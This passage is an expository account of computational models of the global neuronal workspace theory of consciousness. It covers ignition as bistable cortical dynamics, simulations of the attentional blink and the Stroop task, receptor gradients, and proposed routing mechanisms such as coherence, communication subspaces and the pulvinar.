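The switch depends on the strength of the self-excitation. Near the tipping point, a small rise in the rate raises the response by 2.5 times as much, so more activity returns through the loop than entered it. In the loops between cortical areas, a return above 100% meant unlimited growth, but here growth stops because the S-shaped curve flattens near the top. If the curve were less steep, with 0.25 in place of 0.1 in the equation, the return would never exceed 100%. The unit would then have only one resting state for each input, and its activity would fade after every pulse, however strong.

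The pulse of 0.25 corresponds to what Dehaene calls "failed ignition", a brief rise of activity in workspace neurons that dies out without conscious access. He uses it to explain the small prefrontal responses that some unseen stimuli evoke. The idea follows from a bistable system, but it also makes the theory harder to refute. Prefrontal activity on an unseen trial can always count as a failed ignition unless experimenters decide beforehand how large or how long a response has to be to count as a successful one.

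### The simulation of 2003

In 2003, Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux built a switch of this kind from spiking neurons and used it to simulate the attentional blink. Sergent (2005), in *Dynamique de l'accès à la conscience*, reprints the paper alongside the experiments that tested it. The network has 960 neurons in eight columns, each a simplified piece of cortex with its own section of thalamus. Each of its four levels, A to D, has one column for the first target and one for the second. Levels A and B represent perceptual areas, where the two targets do not interfere with each other, and levels C and D represent association areas, where the columns for the two targets inhibit each other.

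As in the Paris group's other simulations, feedforward connections act through AMPA receptors and feedback connections through NMDA receptors. The time constants here are 2.4 milliseconds for AMPA and 40 milliseconds for NMDA. Each level sends feedforward signals only to the next level, but feedback to all the levels below it.

A 40-millisecond stimulus sent a short burst of firing up the four levels. About 80 milliseconds later, feedback from the top levels produced sustained firing. The neurons for the first target then inhibited those for the second in levels C and D, so a second target that arrived 150 milliseconds after the first activated only levels A and B. With a 250-millisecond gap, the activity from the first target had died down, and the second target reached all four levels and ignited. The first ignition ended through spike-rate adaptation, a current that makes neurons harder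 to excite the more they have fired.

To test whether the blink depended on feedback, the team removed the feedback connections, halved their strength or limited them to neighbouring levels. In all three cases the blink disappeared and the second target reached levels C and D even at a gap of 100 milliseconds, so in this network the blink is a side effect of ignition.

For a fixed gap between the targets, activity in level D was high in some runs and low in others, with little in between. The network has no random noise while it runs. The variation came from the neurons' own voltage rhythms, because a stimulus had more effect if it arrived when the neurons were already close to firing. Averaged over many runs, visibility would dip gradually during the blink even if no single run produced a half-visible target.

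Sergent and Dehaene tested this prediction by asking ten people to rate the visibility of the second target, a number word, on a 21-position scale. When the word came 258 milliseconds after the first target, 21.7% of ratings were at the bottom of the scale and 21.4% at the top. The pattern of ratings was close to a mixture of the patterns for words well outside the blink and for trials with no word, and this mixture accounted for more than 91% of the variance.

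The gap in the blink ratings did not come from a habit of choosing the ends of the scale, since subjects could evidently use the middle. In a second experiment, Sergent and Dehaene dropped the first target and showed a masked word for between 14 and 86 milliseconds. The ratings rose gradually with duration and formed a single cluster. A third experiment combined the two designs. When a word lasted 57 milliseconds inside the blink, 15.1% of ratings were at zero and another group clustered around 65%.

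The masking result shows visibility changing by degrees, which is hard to reconcile with a simple switch. Sergent and Dehaene suggest that longer exposures let more detail into consciousness, first a few strokes, then letters, then the word. Entry to the workspace could then be all-or-none even though the amount of detail that enters varies. Subjects did describe seeing more and more detail. But the theory can then accommodate both gradual and abrupt visibility ratings, so ratings alone are weak evidence for it. Recordings of brain activity on single trials are a better test.

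The 2003 paper predicted that as a stimulus gradually gets stronger, activity in prefrontal, parietal and cingulate cortex should jump at some point, together with a late boost in sensory areas and synchronous rhythms across the brain. It also predicted that drugs acting on NMDA or GABA receptors (GABA is the main inhibitory transmitter) should shift the threshold for seeing without necessarily affecting unconscious processing as signals move up the cortical hierarchy. The simulated attentional blink only roughly matched the human one, with a different onset and duration, and the model's neurons had no task beyond responding.

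Later models extend the same design. The network simulated in Dehaene and Changeux's *Ongoing spontaneous activity controls access to consciousness* (2005) could ignite without a stimulus and then block external input. The spiking network in *Recovery from disorders of consciousness* could also learn. It used an ignition followed by sustained reverberation to master trace conditioning, in which an animal must link two events separated by a gap.

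### Forty areas of the macaque cortex

Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access*, simulated 40 areas of the macaque cortex, with connections taken from tracer injections. Unlike a network of eight columns, their model can show where in the cortex ignition should happen. Each area has two excitatory populations and one inhibitory population, and excitation is stronger in areas whose neurons have more dendritic spines.

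The team injected a weak current of varying strength into V1 for 50 milliseconds and added random noise. V1 fired more when the current was stronger, and returned to its baseline soon after the current stopped, regardless of activity in other areas. On some runs, area 9/46d in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex reached a high firing rate after about 200 milliseconds and stayed there. On others, its activity rose briefly and fell back, or did not rise at all. The team counted a run as a detection if the area sustained a rate above 15 spikes per second. A stronger current was detected on about 80% of runs and a weaker one on about 20%, but both led to the same high state when detected.

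About 17 of the 40 areas, most of them frontal or parietal, switched to sustained activity. Late in the trial, they fired at about 40 spikes per second on runs with a detection, compared with about 5 or fewer on the other runs. Runs at a given current differed only in their noise, so the split between the two outcomes came from the network's dynamics, not the stimulus.

Klatzmann and colleagues also checked at each moment whether the rates on different runs formed one cluster or two. The rates formed one cluster just after the stimulus and two after about 100 milliseconds. An earlier study had found the same order in people listening for faint sounds.

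They then trained computer programs to tell detections from misses, each using the activity at a single moment, and tested them on the activity at other moments. Programs trained early in the trial failed on activity soon afterwards, because the pattern was changing quickly. Programs trained on any moment between about 100 and 400 milliseconds worked throughout that period, so the pattern had settled. Programs trained on some of the earliest moments did worse than chance on the late ones. Klatzmann and colleagues suggest that this is because the ignited association areas inhibit the lower areas that were active first, which reverses part of the early pattern.

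To see why runs split, the team reduced an area to one excitatory and one inhibitory population. Like the single unit above, this circuit had a low and a high resting state with a tipping point between them, and the stimulus temporarily abolished the low state. Noise made activity climb faster on some runs than on others. If activity was beyond the tipping point when the stimulus ended, it went on to the high state; otherwise it fell back to the low one. The team calls this change in the number of states a dynamic bifurcation because it lasts only as long as the stimulus.

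### Three ways the cortex could respond

Tracers show how strong a connection is, but not whether it mainly contacts excitatory or inhibitory neurons, or which receptors it uses. The team therefore varied both properties, separately for feedforward and feedback connections, and gave V1 a strong 50-millisecond stimulus. The network behaved in one of three ways:

| Regime | Activity after the stimulus |
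|---|---|
| No bistability | Every area returns to baseline |
| Whole-cortex bistability | Sustained firing in every area |
| Subnetwork bistability | Sustained firing in association areas only |

The subnetwork regime comes closest to recordings from monkeys, where sensory activity is mostly brief and prefrontal activity lasts. It also makes functional sense, because V1 could not respond properly to a new image if the previous one left it firing indefinitely.

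For the network to reach this regime, feedforward connections had to act mainly on excitatory neurons through AMPA receptors, while feedback connections had to act on both excitatory and inhibitory neurons, with a larger contribution from NMDA receptors. The team separately searched for settings that ignited the network within 130 to 200 milliseconds, the range that recordings suggest, and found largely the same ones. Dehaene and Changeux describe a comparable delay for touch. When monkeys felt for a faint vibration, the primary touch area was equally active whether or not they detected it, but within 180 milliseconds the parietal and medial frontal areas responded much more strongly to detected vibrations.

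Fast feedforward excitation lets the signal move up the hierarchy before inhibition catches up, much as in balanced amplification. Slower feedback and the loops within each area then take over. The settings needed for the speed of ignition were compatible with those needed to restrict it to association areas, though the two searches used the same network and so were not independent evidence.

### What AMPA and NMDA receptors do

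Klatzmann and colleagues set the time constant to 2 milliseconds for AMPA receptors and 60 milliseconds for NMDA receptors. Twenty milliseconds after a burst of spikes, less than 0.01% of the AMPA current remains, compared with about 72% of the NMDA current, so only the NMDA current lasts long enough to keep a loop going across gaps in firing.

The larger model divides the receptors between feedforward and feedback connections less sharply than the 2003 network did. The team cut every connection between areas except the feedback link from LIP, a parietal area, to V2, a low-level visual area, and then stimulated LIP for 10 milliseconds. Although this link had one of the largest NMDA contributions in the network, the peak AMPA current in V2 was more than five times the peak NMDA current. The NMDA current lasts much longer, however, so it can still deliver a lot of charge despite its low peak.

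In the model, sustained firing depended heavily on the connections within each area. When NMDA receptors provided 20% of the local excitation, the frontal and parietal areas fired at an unrealistic average of 173 spikes per second. At 80%, they fired at about 40 spikes per second. At 100%, bistability disappeared, apparently because the network needs some fast AMPA excitation to start the slow NMDA excitation.

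Direct evidence for these roles is limited. Klatzmann and colleagues cite recordings in monkey V1 that suggest AMPA receptors drive the feedforward response and NMDA receptors support later, recurrent activity. *A causal role of the NMDA receptor in recurrent processing* states that most evidence for recurrent processing in people has been indirect and has left its biochemistry unclear.

### Receptor counts along the hierarchy

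The model's subnetwork regime produced a testable prediction that the NMDA share of excitation falls from the sensory areas to the association areas (r = −0.71). It falls because low areas receive a lot of feedback, which is relatively rich in NMDA receptors. The share did not fall in the two other regimes.

Many researchers might have expected the opposite, because studies of working memory had linked NMDA receptors to the prefrontal cortex, where activity lasts, and AMPA receptors to early sensory areas, where responses are quick.

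Klatzmann and colleagues compared the prediction with receptor measurements from 109 regions of the macaque cortex. They used autoradiography data, in which radioactive molecules bind to one type of receptor in thin slices of brain and the radioactivity shows how many receptors there are. The number of AMPA and NMDA receptors per neuron increased up the hierarchy, more consistently for AMPA (r = 0.80) than for NMDA (r = 0.70). NMDA receptors' share of the combined total fell (r = −0.81).

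This result reconciles the two lines of research. A prefrontal neuron has more NMDA receptors than a visual one, as the working-memory studies suggest, but the increase in AMPA receptors is even larger. When the team adjusted the model to match the measured densities, it still ignited only in association areas.

The match supports the subnetwork regime over the other two, but it was not a blind test. Earlier studies of human brains had already found a falling NMDA share, and some of the same researchers had published the macaque measurements in 2023. The measurements give only a total for each area, so they cannot show whether a receptor belongs to a feedforward, feedback or local connection. The model's central claim is that the NMDA share is lowest in feedforward connections, higher in feedback connections and highest in local ones. According to Klatzmann and colleagues, nobody has yet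 measured this directly.

### Why ignition is not a seizure

A large amount of activity across the cortex is not enough for conscious access. In a generalized epileptic seizure, huge numbers of neurons on both sides of the brain fire excessively and in step, and the person usually loses consciousness.

In Dehaene's account, ignition activates only a subset of workspace neurons, and the pattern of active and silent neurons determines what the person is conscious of. In the 2003 network, for example, the neurons for one target fired and inhibited those for the other. If every workspace neuron fired, every content would produce the same pattern, and the workspace would have nothing specific to broadcast.

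Ignition is also limited in extent, strength and duration. Fewer than half of the areas in Klatzmann and colleagues' model switched to sustained activity, and those areas settled at a moderate firing rate. In the 2003 network, adaptation ended the firing. Synchrony is a less useful distinction, because the 2003 network also produced synchronized rhythms across distant areas during ignition.

The models suggest that the safe range may be narrow. With different receptors and targets, the 40-area network kept firing everywhere, and some runs of the Joglekar model also produced runaway activity. A brain that ignites many times a minute must have some way of staying in the safe range, but in these simulations the researchers kept activity there by choosing the settings.

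### What the switch leaves unexplained

Klatzmann and colleagues tuned the model so that area 9/46d, in the prefrontal cortex, would be bistable, and they counted a detection whenever that area stayed active. The simulation therefore cannot show that prefrontal cortex is necessary for seeing, because it defines seeing as sustained prefrontal activity. The spread of activity to other areas is more informative, because the wiring and the spine counts largely determined which areas it reached.

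The sustained activity may also have more to do with working memory than with seeing. Klatzmann and colleagues note that the two kinds of activity resemble each other and suggest that they share a mechanism. In their model, the activity lasts until the trial ends or they remove a background "vigilance" input. In most recordings it lasts a few hundred milliseconds, and Dehaene states that conscious access need not last as long as the stimulus. In van Vugt and colleagues' experiment, the monkeys had to remember the circle's position until they could respond, so activity that stored the position would have looked like ignition on trials with a correct report. An experiment in which subjects see something but have no reason to remember it would better separate seeing from remembering.

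The simulations also differ in what ignition does to the sensory areas. In the 2003 network, feedback gives the perceptual levels a late boost on seen trials, and Dehaene's account requires the workspace to draw the relevant processors into the ignited state. In the 2025 model, the early visual areas return to baseline, and the net effect of feedback on lower areas is inhibitory. Klatzmann and colleagues suggest that sensory areas may stay active only when a task needs fine visual detail. Experiments on sustained activity in early sensory cortex have given mixed results, so the evidence does not yet favour either version. The theory would have to explain a broadcast that mostly quietens its receivers differently from one that keeps them active.

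The 40-area model leaves out the layers of the cortex, the different types of inhibitory cell, everything below the cortex and the time signals take to travel along axons. Without these travel times, it matches the recorded 130 to 200 milliseconds only approximately. It has simulated only faint, brief stimuli, so it has yet to reproduce masking, the attentional blink or binocular rivalry, in which the two eyes see different images and awareness alternates between them.

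Klatzmann and colleagues distinguish evidence against their proposed mechanism from evidence against the GNW itself. If the receptors turned out to work differently, the mechanism would be wrong, but the GNW could still be right, with a different mechanism. Finding that people had conscious access without ignition, or ignition without conscious access, would count against the GNW. If ignition turned out to be unrelated to conscious access, the model could still be a good account of how activity in the association cortex switches on.

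Even a perfect match would not explain experience, because light switches and computer memory are also bistable and few people think they experience anything. A workspace theorist can answer that ignition matters because it makes information available to the rest of the brain, but that answer assumes that availability and experience are the same thing, which is disputed.

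## How the workspace selects senders and receivers

After a content ignites the workspace, it still has to lead to the right behaviour. A volunteer who sees the striped patch may have to name its tilt, press a key or remember the tilt for later. According to the GNW, the broadcast makes the tilt available to the processors for all three actions. If every processor acted on it, the volunteer would speak and press the key at the same time, so a task also needs a link from one source to one response.

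Workspace theorists reconcile global access with selective use by treating the workspace as a router. Dehaene calls conscious access "a global and flexible routing system" and illustrates it with the fuel light in a car. The circuit that detects a low tank may drive the light and nothing else. A driver who notices the light can mention it, plan a stop or decide to ignore it. On this view, any content can reach any processor, and the current task determines which processors use it.

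Selective routing determines which source reaches which destination over fixed wiring. Long axons do not grow or retract within a trial, so routing has to change how much effect the existing connections have. In 1998 Dehaene and colleagues proposed that workspace neurons do this through their descending axons, which amplify some processors' signals and extinguish others. The current content of the workspace therefore helps determine both what enters next and which processors act on it.

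### The Stroop simulation

Their simulation of the Stroop task shows how such gating could work. The network has four units for colour words, four for ink colours and four for the spoken names. Each word unit and each colour unit connects directly to the unit for its name. The word connections are stronger, because people read words more often than they name colours. So when the word "blue" appears in green ink, the network answers "blue".

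The workspace can reverse this by multiplying the input to a processor:

activity = s(ascending input × F)

Here s is an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and F is the factor between 0 and 2 that the descending signals set. As an invented example, suppose the word unit and the colour unit both receive an input of 2, and their connections to the names have strengths of 3 and 2. Without the workspace, both units have an activity of 0.88, so the word contributes 2.64 to its name and the colour 1.76. If the workspace sets F to 0.2 for the word and 1.8 for the colour, the activities become 0.60 and 0.97. The word now contributes 1.80 and the colour 1.95, and inhibition between the names turns this small lead into a clear answer.

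Because no unit in the network stands for the rule "name the ink", the network has to find a workspace pattern that has the same effect. Two signals, vigilance and reward, drive the search. Vigilance, which raises the activity of all workspace units, falls by a tenth after each correct answer and rises halfway from its current value to its maximum after each error. Ten correct answers in a row reduce it from 1 to 0.35, and one error then brings it back to about 0.67. The reward signal acts on connections between workspace units that are active together. An error temporarily halves the strength of these connections, which destabilizes the current pattern and lets another replace it.

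With different starting connections, the search took about 5 to 50 trials and always ended in a pattern that favoured the ink colour. This required the random initial wiring to be patchy, so that some parts of the workspace already had roughly suitable connections.

After the search, the network still relied on the workspace to name the ink correctly. Workspace activity stayed high even on the occasional trials when the word and the ink agreed. Any lapse caused an error, which strongly reactivated the workspace. Meanwhile, practice strengthened the connections from colours to names and weakened those from words to names. The network gave longer and longer runs of correct answers without workspace activity, until the processors did the task alone. But when the network had to wait to answer until after the stimulus had gone, even plain colour naming required workspace activity to hold the colour.

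Dehaene and colleagues compared this course with brain-imaging studies. Activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal and anterior cingulate cortex falls as a task becomes automatic and returns when something new happens, and the anterior cingulate responds at the moment of an error. The match is good, but these studies measured effort and practice. In a Stroop task people see the word clearly, which is why it interferes. The simulated workspace reduces the word's influence on the answer, but nothing in the simulation corresponds to becoming unaware of the word. *Apophatic science* also interprets the result more narrowly than as a model of consciousness. It describes this workspace as a place where vigilance and reward signals combine with the input, so that a network can learn the task without explicit rules.

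If a workspace pattern sets the route, a stimulus that never enters the workspace should have little effect on that route. Dehaene predicts that conscious intentions can steer unconscious processing, but that an unconscious stimulus cannot set up top-down control over its own processing. Simon van Gaal has shown, however, that unseen stimuli can influence whether people hold back a response or switch tasks. Dehaene considers these effects tiny and attributes them to failed ignition, which makes this prediction hard to refute too.

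### A router made of spiking neurons

Zylberberg, Fernández Slezak and colleagues (2010), in *The Brain's Router*, simulated the routes themselves. Their network has about 20,000 spiking neurons and 46 million synapses. Two sensory hierarchies, for example one for sounds and one for images, feed a common router, which connects to motor neurons. A separate group of task-setting neurons stores the instructions. A single trial runs as follows:

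1. A stimulus lasting 100 milliseconds raises firing in the lowest sensory level from about 2 to 40 spikes per second. The activity climbs the hierarchy and lasts longer at each level, and the top level holds it as a brief memory.
2. If the stimulus is relevant to the task, the sensory activity also excites the matching task-setting neurons.
3. The router has a separate population for each combination of stimulus and response. A population that receives both the sensory signal and the task signal accumulates activity. One that receives only the sensory signal rises a little and stops short of its threshold.
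4. When a router population reaches the threshold, the motor neurons for its response fire a burst.
5. The burst triggers inhibition that resets the sensory, router and task-setting neurons involved, so the network does not repeat the response.

When the team removed the connections from the sensory areas to the task-setting neurons, a stimulus still produced strong sensory activity but no response.

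The network then performed two tasks in quick succession, as in experiments on the psychological refractory period, with extra units enforcing their order. Signals from the second stimulus passed up the sensory hierarchy on time, and the upper levels held them. They were not routed onward until the first response, because the task-setting neurons for the first task inhibited those for the second. At short gaps, each extra millisecond between the stimuli shortened the second response time by a millisecond. The delay in the second response disappeared once the gap exceeded about 300 milliseconds.

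The effect of making the second task harder depended on which stage became harder. An extra level of sensory processing did not delay the response at short gaps, because the network completed it while the stimulus was waiting. An ambiguous stimulus slowed accumulation in the router and delayed the response at every gap, and people show the same pattern for both kinds of difficulty.

When a mask followed the second stimulus, the network often missed that stimulus instead of responding late, an effect called the attentional blink. This happened because the sensory memory often faded before the route opened. With a gap of 50 milliseconds, the network answered the second task correctly on 49% of trials and gave no answer on 47%. With a gap of 500 milliseconds, it was correct on 90%. Strengthening the first stimulus by 10% shortened the first response time from 396 to 318 milliseconds and raised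 correct answers on the second task from 49% to 76%. This matches experiments with people and is evidence against theories in which the two stimuli simply compete, because under those theories a stronger first stimulus should make the second harder to see.

### Why routing is serial

In Zylberberg and colleagues' network, two tasks take turns even if they use different senses and different hands, because the researchers put inhibition between the task-setting neurons. They acknowledge that only conflicting tasks strictly need this inhibition, but suggest that the brain may apply it to all tasks because tasks sometimes conflict, as in the Stroop test.

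Their other explanation concerns how the router could store its routes. If each combination of stimulus and response had its own population of neurons, 100 stimuli and 100 responses would need 10,000 populations. The brain could use far fewer neurons if each route were a pattern of activity across a shared group. Suppose a router has four units, and route A uses units 1 and 2, B uses 3 and 4, C uses 1 and 3, and D uses 2 and 4. Opening A and B together activates all four units, but so does opening C and D. The motor system could not distinguish the two pairs, so the router would have to open routes one at a time.

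Many prefrontal neurons respond in almost every task an animal performs, as expected with a shared code. But the main simulations used separate populations, so their success does not test this explanation. The model also leaves out most of the broadcast, because it sends a stimulus to one response and returns feedback to sensory areas but has no systems for language, evaluation or long-term memory that could receive the same content. The simulations counted a trial as "seen" when the network gave the correct response.

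Zylberberg and colleagues suggest that the late P3 wave in the EEG, which includes the P3b, may be a large-scale marker of the router. If the wave reflects linking a stimulus to a response, it could be absent when people see something they have no reason to act on, and would then be a poor marker of conscious perception.

### Communication through coherence

Neither simulation explains how a connection between real cortical areas could become effective and then ineffective within a fraction of a second. Pascal Fries proposed an answer in 2005, called communication through coherence. Coherence measures how consistently two signals keep the same timing relation at a given frequency. Groups of neurons often alternate rhythmically between being easy to excite and being blocked by inhibition, and Fries suggested that a signal gets through if it arrives while the receiving group is easy to excite.

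Gamma rhythms have frequencies of 30 to 90 cycles per second. At 50 cycles per second, one cycle lasts 20 milliseconds. Suppose a receiving group of neurons is easy to excite for 5 milliseconds of each cycle, and two other groups send it equally strong signals through equally strong connections. Spikes from the group whose rhythm matches the receiver's arrive during those 5 milliseconds. Spikes from the other group, half a cycle out of step, arrive 10 milliseconds later, when the receiver is inhibited, so they have little effect.

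Fries updated this account in *Rhythms for Cognition* (2015). When attention selects a stimulus, the neurons that represent it show stronger gamma synchronization at a higher frequency, which gives their signal an advantage where it converges with others. Other rhythms may carry the signals that control this selection. *Enhanced behavioral performance through interareal gamma and beta synchronization* reports that in the primate visual system, influence is stronger up the cortical hierarchy in the gamma band and down it in the slower beta band. Descending beta activity also enhances ascending gamma activity, which is roughly what a workspace would need to open a route from above.

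However, coherence could be a result of communication, as Marius Schneider argued in a talk listed by the seminar site World Wide (2021). When a sending area fires rhythmically, it produces rhythmic synaptic currents in the receiving area. Electrodes there pick up these currents, so the two areas appear synchronized even if the receiving neurons have no rhythm of their own.

A simple calculation shows how this could mislead. Suppose the receiver's signal is its own noise, with a power of 1, plus half of the sender's signal. The squared coherence is the share of the receiver's power that comes from the sender. If the sender's power is 1, the share is 0.25/1.25, or 20%. If the sender's power rises to 4, the share is 1/2, or 50%. Squared coherence more than doubles, although the connection is unchanged and no channel has opened.

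Schneider's evidence includes simulations, recordings in which changes in rhythmic power accounted for changes in coherence, and an experiment that silenced a receiving area with light. Dowdall, Schneider and Vinck (2023), in *Attentional modulation of inter-areal coherence explained by frequency shifts*, add that attention changes the frequency of the gamma rhythm in V1. In their model, the sender's peak frequency largely determined how much coherence changed.

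Fries's hypothesis has a lot of circumstantial support, but *Attentional selection and communication through coherence* concludes that definitive causal evidence is lacking. Madan Mohan, Varley and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating oscillatory mechanisms underlying flexible neural communication in the human brain*, note that few studies have tested such theories across the whole brain. To show that rhythms let signals pass between two areas, an experimenter would have to shift the relative timing of the areas' rhythms without changing how strongly either area fires, and then measure which signals get through.

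Schneider's objection is only a limited problem for the GNW. Dehaene interprets long-distance synchrony on seen trials as probably reflecting the broadcast. If coherence results from transmission, synchrony may still indicate that a broadcast is under way, but it would not explain how the workspace directs it.

### Communication subspaces

Another mechanism relies on the sender's pattern of activity. Suppose that a target area responds to the sum of two neurons' firing rates, x + y. If the rates change from (10, 10) to (12, 8), the sum stays at 20 and the target's response stays the same. If they change to (12, 12), the sum rises to 24 and the response changes. The patterns that affect the target form a communication subspace, a small part of the patterns that the sending neurons can produce.

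The same two neurons can send signals to different targets in this way. If another area responds to the difference, x − y, the change to (12, 8) raises its input from 0 to 4, while the change to (12, 12) leaves it at 0. A change to (14, 10) affects both areas. Selective routing would then require a pattern that affects only the intended target, and a broadcast would require one that affects many targets at once.

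Semedo (2019), in *Cortical Areas Interact through a Communication Subspace*, found evidence for such a subspace by recording simultaneously from groups of neurons in several visual areas of macaques. Fluctuations in V2, the area after V1, depended on only a small subset of the activity patterns in V1, and this subset did not include the largest fluctuations that V1 neurons shared. Strong activity in one area can therefore have little effect on the next if its pattern is outside this subset. The doctoral thesis *Inter-Area Communication in the Brain* (2018) reports that the interactions between V1 and V2 change rapidly with the stimulus.

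These recordings show a statistical relation, which could partly reflect input that V1 and V2 share. Javadzadeh and Hofer (2022), in *Dynamic causal communication channels between neocortical areas*, tested influence directly in mice by briefly silencing either V1 or LM, a higher visual area, and recording from the other. Each area affected the other within 100 milliseconds, and the affected group of neurons kept changing while the mouse watched a stimulus. When the stimulus predicted a reward, feedback from LM changed even faster and altered how V1 represented the stimulus. The experiment shows that context changes how one area influences another, but it doesn't show that this change sends selected content to selected receivers.

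Coherence and subspaces may both result from normalization, in which the combined activity of a group of neurons scales down each neuron's response. In the model from *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication*, normalization makes the circuit resonate at certain frequencies, which produces peaks in coherence. It also suppresses weakly driven neurons, so fewer activity patterns can influence the next area. Communication is strongest and the subspace is smallest at the frequencies where coherence peaks.

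### Control by the pulvinar

The pulvinar, the largest nucleus of the primate thalamus, may control these channels from outside the cortex. According to *Intralaminar and medial thalamic influence on cortical synchrony, information transmission and cognition*, visual areas that connect directly generally also connect indirectly through the pulvinar. The pulvinar is therefore well placed to influence the signals between two areas without carrying all of them.

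*Top-down control of cortical gamma-band communication via pulvinar induced phase shifts* describes a 2012 experiment in which Saalmann and colleagues tested this. Monkeys saw a cue showing where a target would appear, then released a lever immediately or later, depending on the target. Between the cue and the target, the team recorded from the pulvinar and two connected visual areas, V4 and TEO. When the monkey attended to the part of the visual field that the neurons covered, rather than elsewhere, coherence at 10 to 15 cycles per second rose between all three pairs of regions. Gamma coherence also rose slightly, but only between V4 and TEO.

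Inactivating the pulvinar gives more direct evidence. *The dorsal lateral geniculate nucleus and the pulvinar as essential partners* cites an experiment in macaques in which inactivation reduced the effects of attention on firing rates and gamma synchrony in V4. But pulvinar lesions can also greatly reduce cortical excitability. Inactivation could therefore weaken attention just by making the cortex less responsive, even if the pulvinar selects nothing.

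Eradath, Pinsk and Kastner, in *A causal role for the pulvinar in coordinating task-independent cortico-cortical interactions*, report that the pulvinar's influence on communication between cortical areas does not depend on the task. If the pulvinar routed signals according to task instructions, its effects should differ between tasks. A constant influence fits better with general support for communication, although the pulvinar could do both.

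### Shortest paths and diffusion

A signal travelling from V1 to the prefrontal cortex usually crosses several links, and models differ on what determines its route. In shortest-path models, the signal takes the quickest or strongest chain of links to its destination, while in diffusion models it spreads along whatever links it meets.

Suppose ten areas each connect only to a central hub, and a signal has to travel from area A to area B. The shortest path goes through the hub and takes two steps. A signal that moves at random also goes first to the hub, but then has only a one in ten chance of going to B. Otherwise it goes to another area, returns to the hub and repeats the process, so it takes 20 steps on average. The shortest path is faster, but it requires the hub to have information about the destination, which random movement doesn't need.

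Copying the signal to every neighbour avoids both problems. The signal reaches B in two steps without using information about the destination, but it also reaches areas that do not need it, so gates are needed at the receiving end to prevent unwanted responses. Copying resembles a broadcast, and it is closer to what single neurons do than choosing one path, because a spike normally travels down all the branches of its axon.

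Reviews by Avena-Koenigsberger and colleagues (2018) and Seguin and colleagues (2023) describe a range of models between the two extremes, and both question the common assumption that brain signals take only shortest paths. In Joglekar and colleagues' spiking model, signals arrived in an order consistent with shortest paths once the weakest links were removed. That order shows which chains of links carried the earliest activity, but it doesn't show whether anything directed the signals along them.

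The choice of model also affects which areas look like a workspace. In *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory*, Kanai (2026) built an artificial network of 64 nodes, four of which formed a workspace, and scored all 635,376 possible groups of four. The workspace ranked first on a measure that counts shortest paths, but 44th on one that adds up routes of every length, where a densely connected hub came top. Kanai attributes the workspace's top ranking on the shortest-path measure to the network's design, which ran many shortest paths through the workspace.

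### Defining access, availability and breadth

Kanai's own measure asks what a group of nodes does to the signals that pass through it. He treats the group as a system inside the rest of the network:

z(t + 1) = A × z(t) + B × u(t)

y(t) = C × z(t)

Here z is the activity of the candidate workspace, u is the activity that reaches it from the rest of the network, and y is what it sends back. The matrix A describes the connections within the candidate, B the connections into it, and C the connections out of it.

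Access into the workspace is reachability, or how well outside activity can drive a candidate workspace into different internal states. Availability is observability, or how well those states can be told apart by their effects on the rest of the network. A workspace needs both, and the same internal states must serve both. Suppose a candidate has two units, and outside signals reach only unit 1 while only unit 2 sends signals out. Without a link between them, the candidate can receive and send signals, but it can't pass on what it receives. If unit 1 drives unit 2 with strength 0.5, an input of 1 produces an output of 0.5 two time steps later.

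Four numbers describe a candidate. Capacity is the largest amount it could pass on if its inputs and outputs matched perfectly, and alignment is the fraction that it does pass on. Effective dimension is the number of distinct signals it can carry. Routed breadth measures how evenly the traffic covers all the pairs of source and target modules. These are the results for groups of four in the artificial network, which had four specialist modules and therefore 16 such pairs:

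| Group | Capacity | Alignment | Effective dimension | Routed breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted workspace | 3.70 | 0.98 | 3.84 | 0.93 |
| Dense hub | 2.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Two receivers and two senders | 2.78 | 0.15 | 2.96 | 0.83 |
| One node from each module | 0.77 | 0.87 | 3.73 | 0.18 |

The hub connects to every module but can carry only one signal, so they all receive the same message, whatever its source. The senders and receivers have strong connections but no good route between them. A breadth of 0.93 is equivalent to spreading the traffic evenly over about 15 of the 16 pairs, and a breadth of 0.18 to spreading it evenly over about three.

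Breadth makes the conflict between broadcasting and routing more precise. A workspace could be able to link any source to any target, yet open only a few of those routes during a task. Kanai simulated a network with a gate that controls which routes are open. The network had the capacity even when the gate was closed, but little passed through until the context aligned inputs and outputs. He suggests that ignition may be a rapid rise in alignment. During a Stroop trial, breadth at ignition might be low even in a workspace that functions well, because the gates would have closed most routes. The theory does not specify whether conscious access requires a content to reach many processors at the time or only to be able to reach them. Kanai leaves it to experiments to determine which of his four quantities matter.

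Kanai also applied the measure to recordings from the brain surface of four macaques, awake and under deep anaesthesia. For groups of four sites, capacity under anaesthesia was about 2.4 times its waking value, while alignment fell to 0.91 times its waking value. More activity passed between areas, but inputs and outputs matched less well. Kanai presents this as a check that the method works on real data, not as a test of workspace theory. His formulation does not explain how contents compete, why access is serial or how one content suppresses another.

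### Evidence from attention and from conscious perception

Most experiments on routing mechanisms concern attention. Studies of coherence usually compare attended and unattended stimuli that are both clearly visible. Saalmann's team measured activity before the target appeared, when there was nothing to see at the attended place. Semedo's recordings from V1 and V2 came from anaesthetized monkeys, so the subspace cannot be sufficient for consciousness. Javadzadeh and Hofer did not compare seen and unseen stimuli. Since attention can also act on unseen stimuli, a mechanism that serves attention may operate entirely before conscious access.

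*Causal modulation of right hemisphere fronto-parietal phase synchrony with Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* comes closer, because its subjects had to detect faint targets. Just before each target, the experimenters gave a short burst of magnetic pulses over the right frontal eye field. Bursts at a regular 30 pulses per second increased synchrony between frontal and parietal electrodes and improved sensitivity to targets on the left, while bursts with irregular timing had neither effect.

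This is causal evidence that rhythmic stimulation of a frontal area can help people see. It is weaker evidence that synchrony opened a channel to the workspace, because the pulses also changed activity within the frontal and parietal areas. The pulses also came before the target, so they may have improved the subjects' attention to the left side. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by keeping attention and the stimulus constant, sorting trials by whether people saw the target, and testing whether the channel to the frontal cortex opened only on seen trials.

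## The thalamus, arousal and anaesthesia

Anaesthesia leaves the long axons of the cortex unchanged, but a signal that can cross the cortex of a waking person usually fails to do so under an anaesthetic. The effect of a connection must therefore depend on the state of the brain. Comparing waking with anaesthesia gives evidence about the level of consciousness, but evidence about its content has to come from comparing trials in which people in the same state see or miss a stimulus.

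### The vigilance signal in a simulated network

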